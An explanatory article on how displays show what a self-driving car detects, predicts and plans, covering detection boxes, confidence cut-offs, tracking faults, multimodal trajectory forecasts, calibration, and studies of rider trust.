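# Displaying what a self-driving car detects, predicts and plans, for engineers, testers and passengers

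## The three layers of the display and the people who use it

A self-driving car's software turns sensor readings into steering and braking. Along the way, it computes three things that a screen can show: which objects surround the car, where they may go next, and which path the car will take. The display usually looks like a bare model of the street, with boxes or figures for other road users and lines for their possible movements. Engineers study detailed versions at their desks, while passengers in driverless taxis see a much plainer one on a cabin screen.

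The display has three layers, which show detected objects, predicted trajectories and the planned path. A trajectory is a path with a time attached to each point, so it specifies speed as well as route. Engineers call the car whose software produces these results the ego vehicle, to distinguish it from the other cars shown.

The layers follow the order in which the software works. *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual sequence. Cameras, radar, lidar, maps and GPS feed a model of the surroundings. The software detects the objects in it, estimates their most likely future states, and then plans a manoeuvre.

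### One pedestrian, from sensors to brakes

Suppose a car is approaching a crossing without traffic lights at 10 metres per second (36 kilometres an hour) while a person walks towards the kerb. Autoware, an open-source driving system, is a useful example of what happens next because its public documentation describes each stage in detail.

Several kinds of sensor can pick up the person. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. Cameras capture colour and enough detail to read a sign or a traffic light. Radar measures distance and speed, and works well in rain and fog. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, argues for combining all three. Tesla relies on cameras alone, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).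 Either way, the sensors supply only raw measurements, none of which is yet labelled "pedestrian".

Detection turns the measurements into a list of objects. *Perception*, design notes from TIER IV, a Japanese company that develops Autoware, lists these fields for each object: a class, a confidence between 0 and 1, a position and orientation, and a shape such as a three-dimensional box. These fields describe the object at a single moment. A tracking step then links detections of the same object over time into a record called a track, which includes an identity number and an estimated velocity.

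Prediction estimates where each tracked object will go next. The modules described in Autoware's *Perception component design* take tracked objects and a map of the lanes, and return possible paths with their probabilities. The pedestrian might get one path over the crossing and another along the pavement. TIER IV explains that the car needs these predictions because it would not move if its software allowed for every conceivable movement, and could hit a pedestrian if the software assumed that everyone was stationary.

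Planning uses these predictions to decide what the car should do. Under the rule in Autoware's *Crosswalk*, the software first checks whether the pedestrian's predicted path enters an area around the crossing. If it does, the software compares how long the car and the pedestrian will each take to reach the point where their paths meet. The car may drive on if it will get there well before the pedestrian (a margin of 4 seconds in the documentation's example settings) or well after (a margin of 13 seconds).

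Say the car is 30 metres from the meeting point and the pedestrian is 4.2 metres from it, walking at 1.4 metres per second. Both will arrive in 3 seconds. Neither margin is met, so the planner inserts a stopping point before the crossing. If the pedestrian had been 12 metres away, they would have needed about 8.6 seconds to get there, and the car would have kept going.

The rule assumes that the car will hold its present speed, because the detailed speed plan comes later. Autoware's developers list this assumption among the reasons why the car is sometimes too cautious or too bold when yielding. The planner also adjusts the stopping point to avoid harsh braking. With one optional setting, it cancels the stop if even strong braking would not be enough.

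Planning outputs a trajectory, which Autoware defines as a sequence of points in space, each with a velocity. Here the velocities fall to zero at the stopping point. Autoware also publishes a separate message with the reason for stopping, slowing or turning, and a display can use this message.

The control stage follows the trajectory. In Autoware's *Control component design*, it computes a target steering angle, speed and acceleration, and a vehicle-specific adapter looks up the pedal positions needed to produce them. Apollo, another open-source system, uses the same sequence and outputs throttle, brake and steering commands.

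### Whether newer systems still have layers to draw

Commercial systems have moved away from this chain. Waymo began with many specialised models, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for reading traffic lights, and has merged them into fewer, larger ones. Axios reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi have gone further, towards end-to-end models, which are neural networks that developers train as a whole to turn sensor data into driving. Such a network does not have to produce a list of pedestrians as an intermediate step.

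Waymo, at least, still uses the lists. The model in its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) learns end to end, but one part still outputs objects, and another predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. A diagram in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows the same outputs. One reason to keep them is that engineers who know what was in a scene can check the object list for anything missing, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, has said that Tesla once used separate modules because they were "so much easier to debug", but gave them up because human values were so hard to write as code.

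Waymo's components pass each other embeddings as well as the object list. Embeddings are long lists of numbers whose meaning the network learned in training, and they may carry details that no programmer chose to record, such as a pedestrian's posture. A screen can easily show the object list but almost nothing of the embeddings, so the display may leave out part of what shaped the car's path.

### A drawing of results, not a camera picture

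The display shows a figure for the pedestrian at the crossing only if the software has detected them. Someone who sees a person through the windscreen but no figure on the screen therefore learns that the software may have missed that person. Camera video alone can't show this, because the pedestrian would appear in it whether or not the software had found them.

Some displays do put the results on top of a real view. Colley and colleagues coloured the detected people and vehicles in a video of a drive through Ulm, to imitate a windscreen with built-in graphics. Only the colouring was computed. Designers at Uber drew cars, lane markings and signs realistically, and used abstract shapes and colours to set apart what the algorithms had worked out (Chen, 2017, *Engineering Uber's Self-Driving Car Visualization Platform for the Web*).

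A car may detect something that its display doesn't show, because a designer may have chosen not to draw it. Colley and colleagues expected people to assume that the car had failed to detect anything the display left out. Autoware's planner also receives loose lidar points that belong to some obstacle and a grid that marks blind spots, neither of which becomes a labelled object. A car can brake in response to either, even when the display shows nobody.

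### What the engineer, the tester and the rider want to know

The engineer usually starts from something that went wrong and tries to find which stage failed. Suppose the car brakes hard at a crossing for no visible reason. Autoware's developers describe several possible causes. Detection may have mistaken a tree or a pole for a pedestrian. Tracking may have lost someone in a crowd and then given them a new identity number, so that a new pedestrian seemed to appear suddenly. If the car stopped while pedestrians had a red light, the map may lack the link between that light and the crossing. Each fault needs a different repair, though the braking feels the same to someone in the car.

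Errors in one layer also carry into the next. If tracking in the earlier scene estimates the pedestrian's speed at 0.5 metres per second instead of 1.4, the pedestrian seems to need 8.4 seconds to reach the meeting point, and by the crossing rule the car may go first. The display shows the pedestrian in the right place, and the planner has followed its rule correctly. The error is visible only in the predicted trajectory, which advances too slowly.

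The tester needs a repeatable scene to judge whether a new version of the software is better than the old one. Autoware's *Driving through a crosswalk* is a tutorial in which the user places a dummy pedestrian on a simulated crossing, starts the car, and checks that it slows, stops, waits a few seconds and drives on. The display marks the crossing as the cause of the stop. This matters because if the traffic light is also red, a car that missed the pedestrian entirely would stop in the same place, and a tester who looked only at the car's motion would pass it.

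Riders, the passengers in driverless cars, have a simpler question: has the car detected that person, and what will it do? They do not need data fields to answer it. The experts interviewed for *I Drive — You Trust* (Wiegand, Schmidmaier and colleagues, 2019) thought that a model of the surroundings would be enough for most people, and one called trajectory planning "too complex for normal users". Non-experts in the same study knew that the car had sensors and algorithms but overestimated what it could do, and one wrote that it could "foresee dangers". A display for riders has to work for people who start out overestimating the car.

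### Who can act on what the display shows

The driver of a supervised car, such as a Tesla, may see a similar drawing but must watch the road and be ready to take over while the car steers itself. A driverless car has nobody in that role, and Waymo tells its passengers that they do not need to know how to drive.

Marketing has blurred the line between supervised and self-driving systems. Tesla sells its supervised system in the United States as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). A Tesla advertisement features a 93-year-old who, according to the company's fine print, must still watch the road. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, points out that the drivers who most need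 such a system may be the least able to supervise it.

The driver of a supervised car can potentially act on what the display shows. If the planned path runs straight over a crossing while a person steps off the kerb, the driver can brake. But the driver has only seconds to do so, and looking at the screen means looking away from the pedestrian. A rider in a driverless car has time to study the display but can do little in response beyond asking the car to pull over or calling the company. So a display that suits one of them may be wrong for the other, and the results of an experiment on riders don't necessarily apply to drivers.

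### Trust and situation awareness

Companies and researchers often justify rider displays by saying that they build trust. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that many later driving studies build on, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. A rider who expects the car to stop for a pedestrian, and who could be hurt in a crash, trusts it in this sense. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, which is a behaviour. A driver may trust the automation but not use it because there isn't time to switch it on. Questionnaires can therefore measure trust without showing whether people would rely on the car.

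Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. If a supervised car handles clear motorways well and fog badly, a driver with calibrated trust is more alert in fog. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's ability, as when the driver of a supervised car watches a film. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of the system's ability. Kraus (2019), in *The more you know*, gives the example of drivers who keep control although the automation would do better overall.

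People can also trust one part of a system and not another. A rider might have good reason to rely on the car to detect pedestrians but less reason to rely on its predictions of where they will walk. A display with separate layers could in principle help riders make this distinction, which a single "all is well" light could not. Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust" and to show a system's intermediate results in a form its users can understand, which is close to what the three layers do. Experiments can test whether riders respond as the theory predicts.

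Situation awareness, the term researchers use for knowing what is going on, is separate from trust in the car. Endsley, in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is around, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Wiegand and colleagues tested people in a simulated car that slowed down in a forest because of a deer behind a tree. People who reported a deer and a slowing car had reached perception. Those who understood that the car was slowing because of the deer had reached comprehension, and those who realised that the deer could end up in the car's way had reached projection.

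The layers of the display match two of these levels fairly well. Detected objects help with perception, and predicted trajectories and the planned path help with projection, but no layer is dedicated to comprehension. In another of Wiegand and colleagues' scenes, the car stopped at a green light because it had received a message over a data link that an emergency vehicle might cross. A display of the visible road users and a planned path ending at the junction would have been accurate, but the rider still would not have known why the car had stopped.

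## How detected objects are drawn

A detector's output for one pedestrian is a short list of numbers. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) uses eight: three for the centre of a box, three for its length, width and height, one for the angle it faces, and a confidence score. The full record also includes the class, speed and track number, and engineering displays have a usual way of drawing each item.

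| Stored in the software | Usual drawing |
|---|---|
| Position | The place where the box stands |
| Size | The length, width and height of the box |
| Heading | An arrow towards the object's front |
| Speed | A second arrow, longer for faster objects |
| Class | A colour, or a model of a car, cyclist or person |
| Confidence | A number beside the box, or no box at all below a cut-off |
| Track number | A text label that stays with the object |

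The colours for each class of object are a convention that varies between tools. In Apollo's *How to Run the Fusion Obstacle Visualization Tool*, cars have green boxes, pedestrians pink, cyclists blue and unknown objects purple. *vision_msgs_rviz_plugins*, a display add-on for the open-source robot software framework ROS, uses orange for cars, blue for people and yellow for cyclists. A blue box therefore marks a cyclist in the Apollo tool but a person in the ROS add-on. Autoware draws every class in the same colour unless the user switches on separate ones.

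Autoware can also add solid models to the boxes. It chooses between a sedan and an SUV by comparing the car's height with its length, but it has measured only the box, not the body style. Realistic displays contain a good deal of detail that the software hasn't measured.

Autoware gives each detected object a probability that it exists and a separate confidence in its class. The first can be very high when the second is low, and the class list in ROS's *ObjectClassification* includes "unknown" and "hazard" for such cases. It also has classes for things a car can safely drive over, such as a leaf, or under, such as an overpass. If a display drew all of these as the same plain box, a leaf would look like an obstacle in the car's path.

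ROS's *Object* specifies that speed is valid only for a tracked object, so if the box is in the right place but the speed arrow is wrong, tracking is the first thing to check.

### The view from above and the camera overlay

The view from above is a scale plan of the street, so an engineer can measure the gap between two cars or see that a box straddles a lane line. It provides no independent evidence that an object is real unless the display also draws the raw lidar points underneath.

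An overlay supplies that evidence by drawing the boxes on the camera image. To place a mark, the display has to convert a position in metres into a pixel. For the horizontal direction the formula is

u = f X / Z + c

where X is the object's distance to the right of the camera's axis, Z is its distance ahead, f is the focal length in pixels, and c is the pixel column at the centre of the image. With f = 1000 and c = 960, a pedestrian 2 m to the right and 20 m ahead gets a mark at 1000 × 2 / 20 + 960 = 1060. A matching formula gives the row, and repeating both for the eight corners produces the box.

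Because the formula divides by Z, an overlay shows errors in distance poorly. If the software wrongly places the same pedestrian 2.5 m to the right and 25 m ahead, the mark still falls at 1060. Only the box's size changes, with a 1.7 m tall box shrinking from 85 pixels to 68, which is easy to overlook. The view from above, however, shows the pedestrian 5 m too far up the road. Engineers therefore need both views, and Apollo's older camera tool puts them side by side in one window.

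The overlay also depends on good alignment. Some of the sources Chen describes give positions in latitude and longitude, others on a map grid or relative to the car, and the display must convert them all to one system. Uber (2019) lists matching the timing of different data streams as another common difficulty. If the car is turning at 20 degrees a second and the image is a tenth of a second older than the boxes, every mark shifts sideways by about 35 pixels, or 70 cm at a distance of 20 m. When all the boxes are off in the same direction, the cause may be misalignment rather than a fault in the detector.

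Even with correct alignment, the boxes can be wrong. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) moved a published camera detector to a car with five cameras and supplied the right calibration. Its mean average precision for vehicles was 0.041, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rises as a detector finds more objects and falls with false detections. The network's output still depended on properties of the cameras it was trained with, such as their height. Correcting for these without retraining raised the score to 0.420.

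### Coloured pixels and occupancy grids

Boxes suit cars and people but not a pavement or a hedge. Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, so a display can tint the road one colour and the vegetation another. Colley and colleagues used it for the windscreen graphics in their Ulm video. The colouring follows an object's outline closely, but by itself it does not show distance, speed or track number, and two pedestrians who overlap in the image merge into one patch.

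The colours can also flicker. In drone footage, *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) found that between 16% and 29% of pixels changed class from one sampled frame to the next, depending on the method. The drone's own movement explains some of this, but in a separate comparison over five scenes, correcting for it reduced one method's figure only from 30% to 26%. These rates may not apply to cars, whose cameras record a different kind of scene.

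An occupancy grid divides the space around the car into small cells and stores whether something occupies each one, regardless of its class. A forked branch lying across a lane may match none of the detector's classes, and a box around it would include a lot of empty road. The grid fills only the cells that the branch covers. Cells that the sensors can't observe can have a separate colour, so that "empty" and "unknown" look different. However, a grid that stores only occupancy doesn't distinguish a group of people from a wall of the same shape, and it has no track numbers to follow.

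Uber's 2017 display combined several of these approaches. Chen describes realistic cars, simple raised outlines for other objects on the road, and loose points for anything the software had not yet identified.

### Detections below the cut-off

Detectors produce many doubtful detections, and drawing them all would make a display unreadable, so most displays draw only those above a confidence cut-off. Suppose a detector reports a parked car with a confidence of 0.9, a cyclist with 0.55, and a pedestrian half-hidden by a van with 0.3. With a cut-off of 0.5, the screen shows the car and the cyclist but not the pedestrian, although the car's software may still keep the pedestrian detection.

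Some recent systems deliberately use such weak detections. The traffic tracker in *TUMTraf EMOT* (2025) first matches high-confidence boxes to existing tracks, then tries to match low-confidence boxes to the remaining tracks. If the pedestrian was in plain view a moment ago, the 0.3 detection can keep that person's track going. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) describes a driving system that flags detections below its threshold as possible unknown objects. In either case, the planner could brake for something that a display with a 0.5 cut-off leaves out.

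The planner may also use the same cut-off as the display, in which case its calculations leave out the pedestrian. The spot on the screen is empty in both cases, so an empty spot does not prove that the car detected nothing. An engineer can check by lowering the display's cut-off to 0.25, which brings back the pedestrian along with any false detections that score as highly. Riders normally can't change the cut-off.

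The same confidence cut-off can be strict for one detector and lax for another because, as Wang and colleagues point out, dividing all of a detector's scores by the same number would leave its performance unchanged. A cut-off of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean "more likely than not". Confidence is also a poor guide to danger. In a study of several robots working together, *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026), the lowest confidence in each cycle explained 9% of the variation in risk, while the layout of the obstacles explained 37%. A half-hidden pedestrian with a low confidence score may well be the most important object in the scene.

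### What faults look like on the screen

If a detector misses an object entirely, the display leaves its spot empty at every confidence cut-off. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran two research detectors, one using only cameras and the other only lidar, on nuScenes, a public set of drives in Boston and Singapore. At a cut-off of 0.3, the share of labelled objects that neither detector found was 5% within 10 m of the car and 58% beyond 50 m. Across all distances, it was 37% for pedestrians and 46% for bicycles.

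Those figures probably overstate how many pedestrians would be missing from a display. Some of the pedestrians counted as missed may have been detected with scores below 0.3. The researchers also required the detected box to overlap the true one by more than 30%, measured as shared area divided by combined area. If a pedestrian's box is 60 cm wide and 35 cm out of place, the overlap is only 26%, so the pedestrian counts as missed even though a screen would show a figure in nearly the right spot.

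Combining sensors reduces the problem. In this study, the camera detector had a mean average precision of 55 out of 100, the lidar detector had 65.5, and the best detector that combined the two had 72. A camera and radar system in *Control Your Queries* (2026) reached 59 on the same data. But the benchmark leaves out labelled objects that returned no lidar or radar signal, according to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026). These scores therefore don't cover some of the hardest cases.

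How much a missing box matters depends on where it is missing. In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) place hypothetical objects in a scene and check whether the planner's action would change. For a simple braking planner, the places where an object would change the action form a corridor ahead of the car. Missing a vehicle far from the car's path changes nothing, but missing one that cuts in ahead can change whether the car slows gently or brakes hard. The researchers colour this corridor orange in their diagrams, and an engineer's display could use the same colouring to mark empty spots worth rechecking.

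A ghost is a box drawn where there is no object, such as a pedestrian's outline around bare road. In the sensitive corridor, a ghost can trigger hard braking. Trackers filter out many ghosts by waiting. The drone tracker in *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (2026), for example, confirms a new track only after several matches in a row. This wait also delays the display of real objects. If a car's tracker required three more matches after the first detection, from cameras running at 12 frames a second, a pedestrian would appear a quarter of a second late. A car travelling at 10 metres per second would cover 2.5 m in that time.

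A box flickers when it blinks on and off while the object stays in view. This happens more often because the detection score hovers around the cut-off than because computing is slow. With a cut-off of 0.5, for example, scores of 0.52, 0.48 and 0.53 make the box vanish for the middle frame. Speed is less often the problem, since *FastBEVFusion* (2026) presents a detector that handles 50 frames a second on a desktop graphics card, about four times the rate of the nuScenes cameras. *Albireo* (2026) describes how tracking can make flicker worse. If the tracker deletes a track at the first miss and then needs several matches to accept a new one, a one-frame gap grows to several frames. Albireo's tracker keeps a track through two misses. In trials, keeping tracks through five or eight misses reduced accuracy because boxes stayed on after they should have gone.

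A steady picture is weak evidence of a steady detector because, as Wang and colleagues note, good tracking hides instability in the underlying detections. When they measured stability directly, they found no clear link between it and the usual accuracy scores. To judge the detector, an engineer has to display its raw boxes instead of the tracks.

When a detected object's class changes, its box stays in place but its colour or figure switches, for example from cyclist to pedestrian and back. ROS's *ContinentalArs548Object*, the record for one type of car radar, holds a separate probability for each class. If the display shows only the most probable class, a shift from 48% cyclist and 46% pedestrian to 46% cyclist and 48% pedestrian changes the figure. A change of class can also affect predictions, because software may expect cyclists and pedestrians to move differently. Repeated changes of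 class preceded the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a woman.

Swapped tracks are harder to spot. When two pedestrians pass each other, the tracker may swap their numbers, so that 17 becomes 18 and 18 becomes 17. Both boxes are still correct in every frame, so a display without track numbers shows nothing wrong. Path colours can also reveal a swap. Autoware's display colours each predicted path by the object's identity, so the two paths exchange colours. According to *Radar-Informed 3D Multi-Object Tracking under Adverse Conditions* (2026), the main cause of swaps is matching a new detection to the wrong track. Trackers are improving. The one in *Delving into Dynamic Scene Cue-Consistency for Robust 3D Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) made 31% fewer identity switches on nuScenes than an earlier system.

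If the software reverses a car's heading, the display shows the car back to front. This often happens because a car's box looks much the same from either end. ROS's *TrackedObjectKinematics* has a special value for this case, which means that the software has identified the car's long axis but picked the front arbitrarily. The error is invisible on a plain box, but it shows up in a display that draws separate arrows for heading and movement, such as the one in Apollo's *Dreamview Usage Table*, because the arrows point in opposite directions. The arrows also point in opposite directions when a car is backing out of a parking space, so the engineer has to check the camera image before calling it a fault.

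Smaller errors in heading and position can also cause problems. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the box around a stationary vehicle shook from frame to frame, and the software wrongly predicted that the vehicle was about to merge into traffic.

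## How predicted trajectories and their probabilities are drawn

Suppose the ego vehicle is about to cross a junction and another car is approaching from the opposite side. The other driver may go straight on, turn right, or turn left across the ego vehicle's path. Sensors cannot detect which of these the driver intends, so the prediction software outputs several distinct trajectories, called modes, and gives each a probability. In this scene, the modes are straight on (0.55), right turn (0.35) and left turn (0.10).

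Software that predicts only one trajectory can choose a path that no driver would take. Training penalises it for its distance from what drivers did, which pulls its prediction towards the average of the possible paths. At a T-junction where half the cars turn left and half turn right, the average path runs straight ahead into whatever is opposite. *MultiPath* (Chai, Sapp and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Waymo, showed this on an artificial junction with three branches. A model limited to one trajectory predicted the mean of all three, while a model with three modes recovered the branches and their probabilities.

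A model that can predict several modes won't necessarily use them. Another model in the same test could output five trajectories but ended up with only one or two distinct ones. So a single line at a junction may mean that the driver is predictable, or that the model lost the alternatives during training.

### The forecast as a formula

Chai and colleagues separate uncertainty about what a driver intends from uncertainty about how exactly the driver will do it, such as how wide they will take a turn. The modes represent the first, and a Gaussian (bell-shaped) spread around each trajectory represents the second. Together they give

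p(s | x) = Σₖ wₖ Πₜ N(sₜ; mₖₜ, Cₖₜ)

where s is a possible future trajectory, sₜ is the position at time step t, and x is everything the software has observed, including past movements and the map. The modes are numbered k = 1 to K and the time steps t = 1 to T. The weight wₖ is the probability of mode k, and the weights add up to 1. N is the Gaussian density. Its centre mₖₜ is the position that mode k predicts at time t, and its covariance Cₖₜ sets the size and direction of the spread. Πₜ multiplies the densities over all time steps, and Σₖ adds up the modes. The result, p(s | x), is higher for trajectories that the software considers more likely.

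Multiplying over time steps treats the errors at different moments as independent once the mode is known. This is a simplification because a driver who is off the predicted line now will probably still be off it half a second later.

To draw the spread, a designer has to decide what share of outcomes the outline should contain. If the standard deviation is σ in each direction, the probability that the car is within a distance r of the predicted point is

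1 − exp(−r² / 2σ²)

If the predicted position is normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ in each direction, the circle that contains 95% of outcomes has a radius of 2.45σ, or about 2.9 m when σ is 1.2 m. The more familiar figure of 1.96 standard deviations applies along a single line. A circle with that radius would contain only 85% of outcomes, and one with a radius of one standard deviation only 39%, so an outline is hard to interpret unless the display states its percentage. If the standard deviation is 3 m along the road and 0.6 m across it, the 95% outline is an ellipse that extends 7.3 m ahead and behind but only 1.5 m to each side.

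The circle surrounds the predicted position of the car's centre, so the bodywork can stick out beyond it. The 95% also applies only if the driver follows that mode. For the left turn, the probability that the car's centre is inside the circle is 0.10 × 0.95, or 9.5%. If the display draws all three circles equally boldly, the left turn looks as likely as going straight on.

### What a single line leaves out

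A display that draws only the most likely trajectory shows the oncoming car passing harmlessly and leaves out the less likely left turn. The ego vehicle may still slow down for that turn, because planners weigh how bad a collision would be as well as how probable it is. An engineer who sees only the display could wrongly conclude that the planner braked for no reason.

Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, accepted this limitation in a study with real footage. Their software computed six possible trajectories for each vehicle over the next three seconds, but they drew only the most probable one to avoid clutter. Drawing all six for ten vehicles would have produced 60 lines. Avoiding clutter is sensible on a screen for riders, but this choice hides less probable trajectories such as the left turn.

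### Lines, fans, ellipses and heat maps

Drawing one line per mode keeps the alternatives separate. *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction* (Marvi, Rist and colleagues, 2025) makes less probable lines more transparent. In the oncoming-car scene, this would make the left turn the faintest line, although it matters most to the ego vehicle. An engineer's display can avoid the problem by setting a minimum opacity and printing the probability beside each line.

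Lines also don't show timing unless they have marks at regular intervals. A driver may follow the same route whether they give way or drive on, so the two predicted trajectories can look like one. The number of lines doesn't show how uncertain the software is either. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) grouped 64 sampled trajectories for each road user into 12 representative ones for their evaluation. The number 12 was a setting, and some of the 12 could differ only slightly in speed or path.

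A fan fills the area that the car might reach and widens with time, so a viewer can see that the distant future is less certain. But a single fan stretching from the left turn to the right turn would cover parts of the junction that no mode enters. It would also look the same if the left turn had a probability of 0.40 instead of 0.10. Drawing a separate fan for each mode avoids covering those unused areas, but still doesn't show how probable each mode is.

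Ellipses show the spread of predicted positions at particular moments most precisely, but the number of ellipses grows quickly. Showing three modes at six moments for ten vehicles takes 180 of them. They suit an engineer who has selected one road user to study.

For a heat map, the software evaluates the formula at each cell of a grid and colours the cell by the result, usually for one moment at a time. This adds the modes together, so the map shows where a car might be but not which manoeuvre would take it there. A mode's peak density is w / (2πσ²), so doubling the spread divides the peak by four. If the straight path has a spread of 1.2 m and the left turn 2.4 m, the left turn's wider spread and lower weight together make its peak 22 times lower. The left turn would be almost invisible on an ordinary colour scale, but a logarithmic scale would keep it visible. Chai and colleagues dealt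 with the wide range by rescaling the colours for each plot and time step, and they warn that the resulting colours are not directly comparable.

For finding faults, separate lines with time marks and printed probabilities are probably the best default, with ellipses available on request. What suits riders is less clear.

### What experiments show about colour and transparency

In the first of their two 2023 experiments, Colley and colleagues showed 280 people in the United States a two-minute video of a simulated ride through a busy city. Each person saw one of 13 versions. Twelve showed trajectories as a line, a double line marking the vehicle's edges, or a widening cone, each with and without colour and with and without transparency. The thirteenth had no trajectories. The colour ran from blue near the vehicle (high certainty) to red at the far end (low certainty). Transparency made the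 far end fade out.

No version was clearly best, and none differed significantly from showing nothing in trust, perceived safety, mental workload or situation awareness. Colley and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that colour conveys uncertainty best. Their evidence for this is weak, because colour affected some ratings but only in combination with transparency or shape. They chose a coloured line for their second experiment partly because earlier researchers had used one. The evidence against transparency was better, as it slightly lowered people's ratings of their own understanding.

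With about 21 people per version, the experiment could have missed small effects. It also had little uncertainty to communicate, because the simulated vehicles followed scripted routes and every prediction was right. The colour showed only how far ahead a point lay, so at the same speed, a driver who might do anything would have had the same blue-to-red line as one who was certain to go straight. The experiment therefore didn't test whether riders could tell a 0.55 mode from a 0.10 mode.

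In an earlier experiment on colour and other visual properties, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2018) asked 46 people to sort pictures by urgency, as reported in *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving*. The pictures showed three levels of each of 11 properties, such as hue, size and transparency. One group saw markings about the car's steering, and the other saw markings about its braking and acceleration. Hue produced the most consistent order, scoring 0.96 and 0.99 out of 1 in the two groups. People also liked hue best, rating it 83 and 79 out of 100. Transparency was rated 68 and 59, which placed it second or close to second in each group.

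But participants saw still images with all three levels side by side, which a rider never would. The only hues were blue, purple and red. Kunze and colleagues also asked about urgency because people in pilot tests had struggled with the idea of system uncertainty. Participants agreed that red was more urgent than blue, which is different from reading red as "less certain". In the oncoming-car scene, a red end on the straight trajectory would mean that the software is unsure of the car's distant position, but a rider might take it as a warning of danger there.

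### How engineers score a forecast

To score a predictor, engineers give it the start of a recorded scene and compare its forecast with what happened next. Argoverse 2, a widely used public dataset, accepts up to six modes for each road user. Four measures are common. In the formulas, yₜ is the road user's actual position at time t, and the vertical bars mean straight-line distance.

| Measure | Definition |
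|---|---|
| minADE, minimum average displacement error | minₖ (1/T) Σₜ \|mₖₜ − yₜ\|: the average distance from the truth, for the closest mode |
| minFDE, minimum final displacement error | minₖ \|mₖₜ − yₜ\| at t = T: the distance at the last time step, for the closest mode |
| Miss rate | The share of cases in which no mode ends close enough to the truth |
| Brier-minFDE | minFDE + (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the mode that ended closest |

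Benchmarks score predictions differently. According to *LANet* (2025), Argoverse 2 counts a miss when every predicted trajectory ends more than 2 m from the true endpoint, and it calculates minADE from the trajectory with the closest endpoint, even if another has a lower average error. Waymo's *Motion Prediction*, the rules of a public forecasting contest, sets a permitted error that depends on the road user's speed and how far ahead the position is predicted.

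If the oncoming car turns left, the straight, right-turn and left-turn modes end 4.0, 6.0 and 0.8 m from its true position. The minFDE is 0.8 m, so the case doesn't count as a miss. The Brier-minFDE is 0.8 + (1 − 0.10)² = 1.61. It would have been 0.96 if the software had given the left turn a probability of 0.60 instead of 0.10. A single-line display would show only the most likely mode, which is off by 4.0 m.

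A predictor gets a low minimum error if any one of its modes is accurate, even an improbable one. Including such a mode is useful to a planner that considers every mode, but a viewer doesn't know in advance which line will be accurate. Weighting each error by its mode's probability gives a higher error of 4.4 m in this example. On Argoverse 2, the more accurate version of Marvi and colleagues' model had a minFDE of 1.78 m but a probability-weighted final error of 7.49 m. Its miss rate was 0.29, so in nearly three cases out of ten, no line would have ended close enough to the true position even if the display had shown every mode.

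These measures are also weak tests of the probabilities. The penalty in Brier-minFDE is at most 1, so even a very wrong probability adds no more to the score than an extra metre of error. Waymo's contest ranks entries mainly by a score that depends only on the order of the confidences, which need not add up to 1.

### Checking whether 10% means 10%

If the software gives the left turn a 10% chance and the car turns left, the forecast was not necessarily wrong. To test it, an engineer collects many modes with probabilities near 0.10, such as 0.05 to 0.15, and counts how many turned out to be the mode closest to what happened. Of 2,000 such modes with an average probability of 0.10, about 200 should be the closest. If 350 are, the software's probabilities for these modes are too low. With only 50 modes, the expected number is 5, and anything from 1 to 9 could easily be chance, so an engineer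 can't judge the probabilities from one drive.

Repeating the count for other ranges of probability produces a reliability diagram, which plots predicted against observed frequency. As *Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains, the two are equal in every range if the predictor is perfectly calibrated. The expected calibration error is the average gap between them, weighted by the number of forecasts in each range. Engineers can similarly check whether the 95% circles contain 95% of real positions. *DD-MDN* (2026) describes a predictor of human movement trained to achieve this match at each time step.

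Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If 55% of cars at junctions go straight, 35% turn right and 10% turn left, a predictor could repeat those three numbers for every car and pass a calibration test. It would give a 10% chance of a left turn even to a car already halfway through one.

Recent predictors can be very well calibrated. Marvi and colleagues reduced the expected calibration error of their mode probabilities to 0.01 on Argoverse 2, though probability-weighted errors rose slightly. *CoSel* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.008 to 0.013 on 22 routes in two simulated towns. But its estimates of collision risk, which also depend on detection, were much less accurate. With detections from both the car and roadside sensors, trajectories with a predicted risk of 0.35 led to contact only 24% of the time. With the car's detections alone, 7.1% of trajectories with a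 predicted risk of zero led to contact. Adding the roadside sensors cut this to 2.9%, which suggests that many of those collisions involved road users that the car had not detected, and for which the predictor therefore had no modes.

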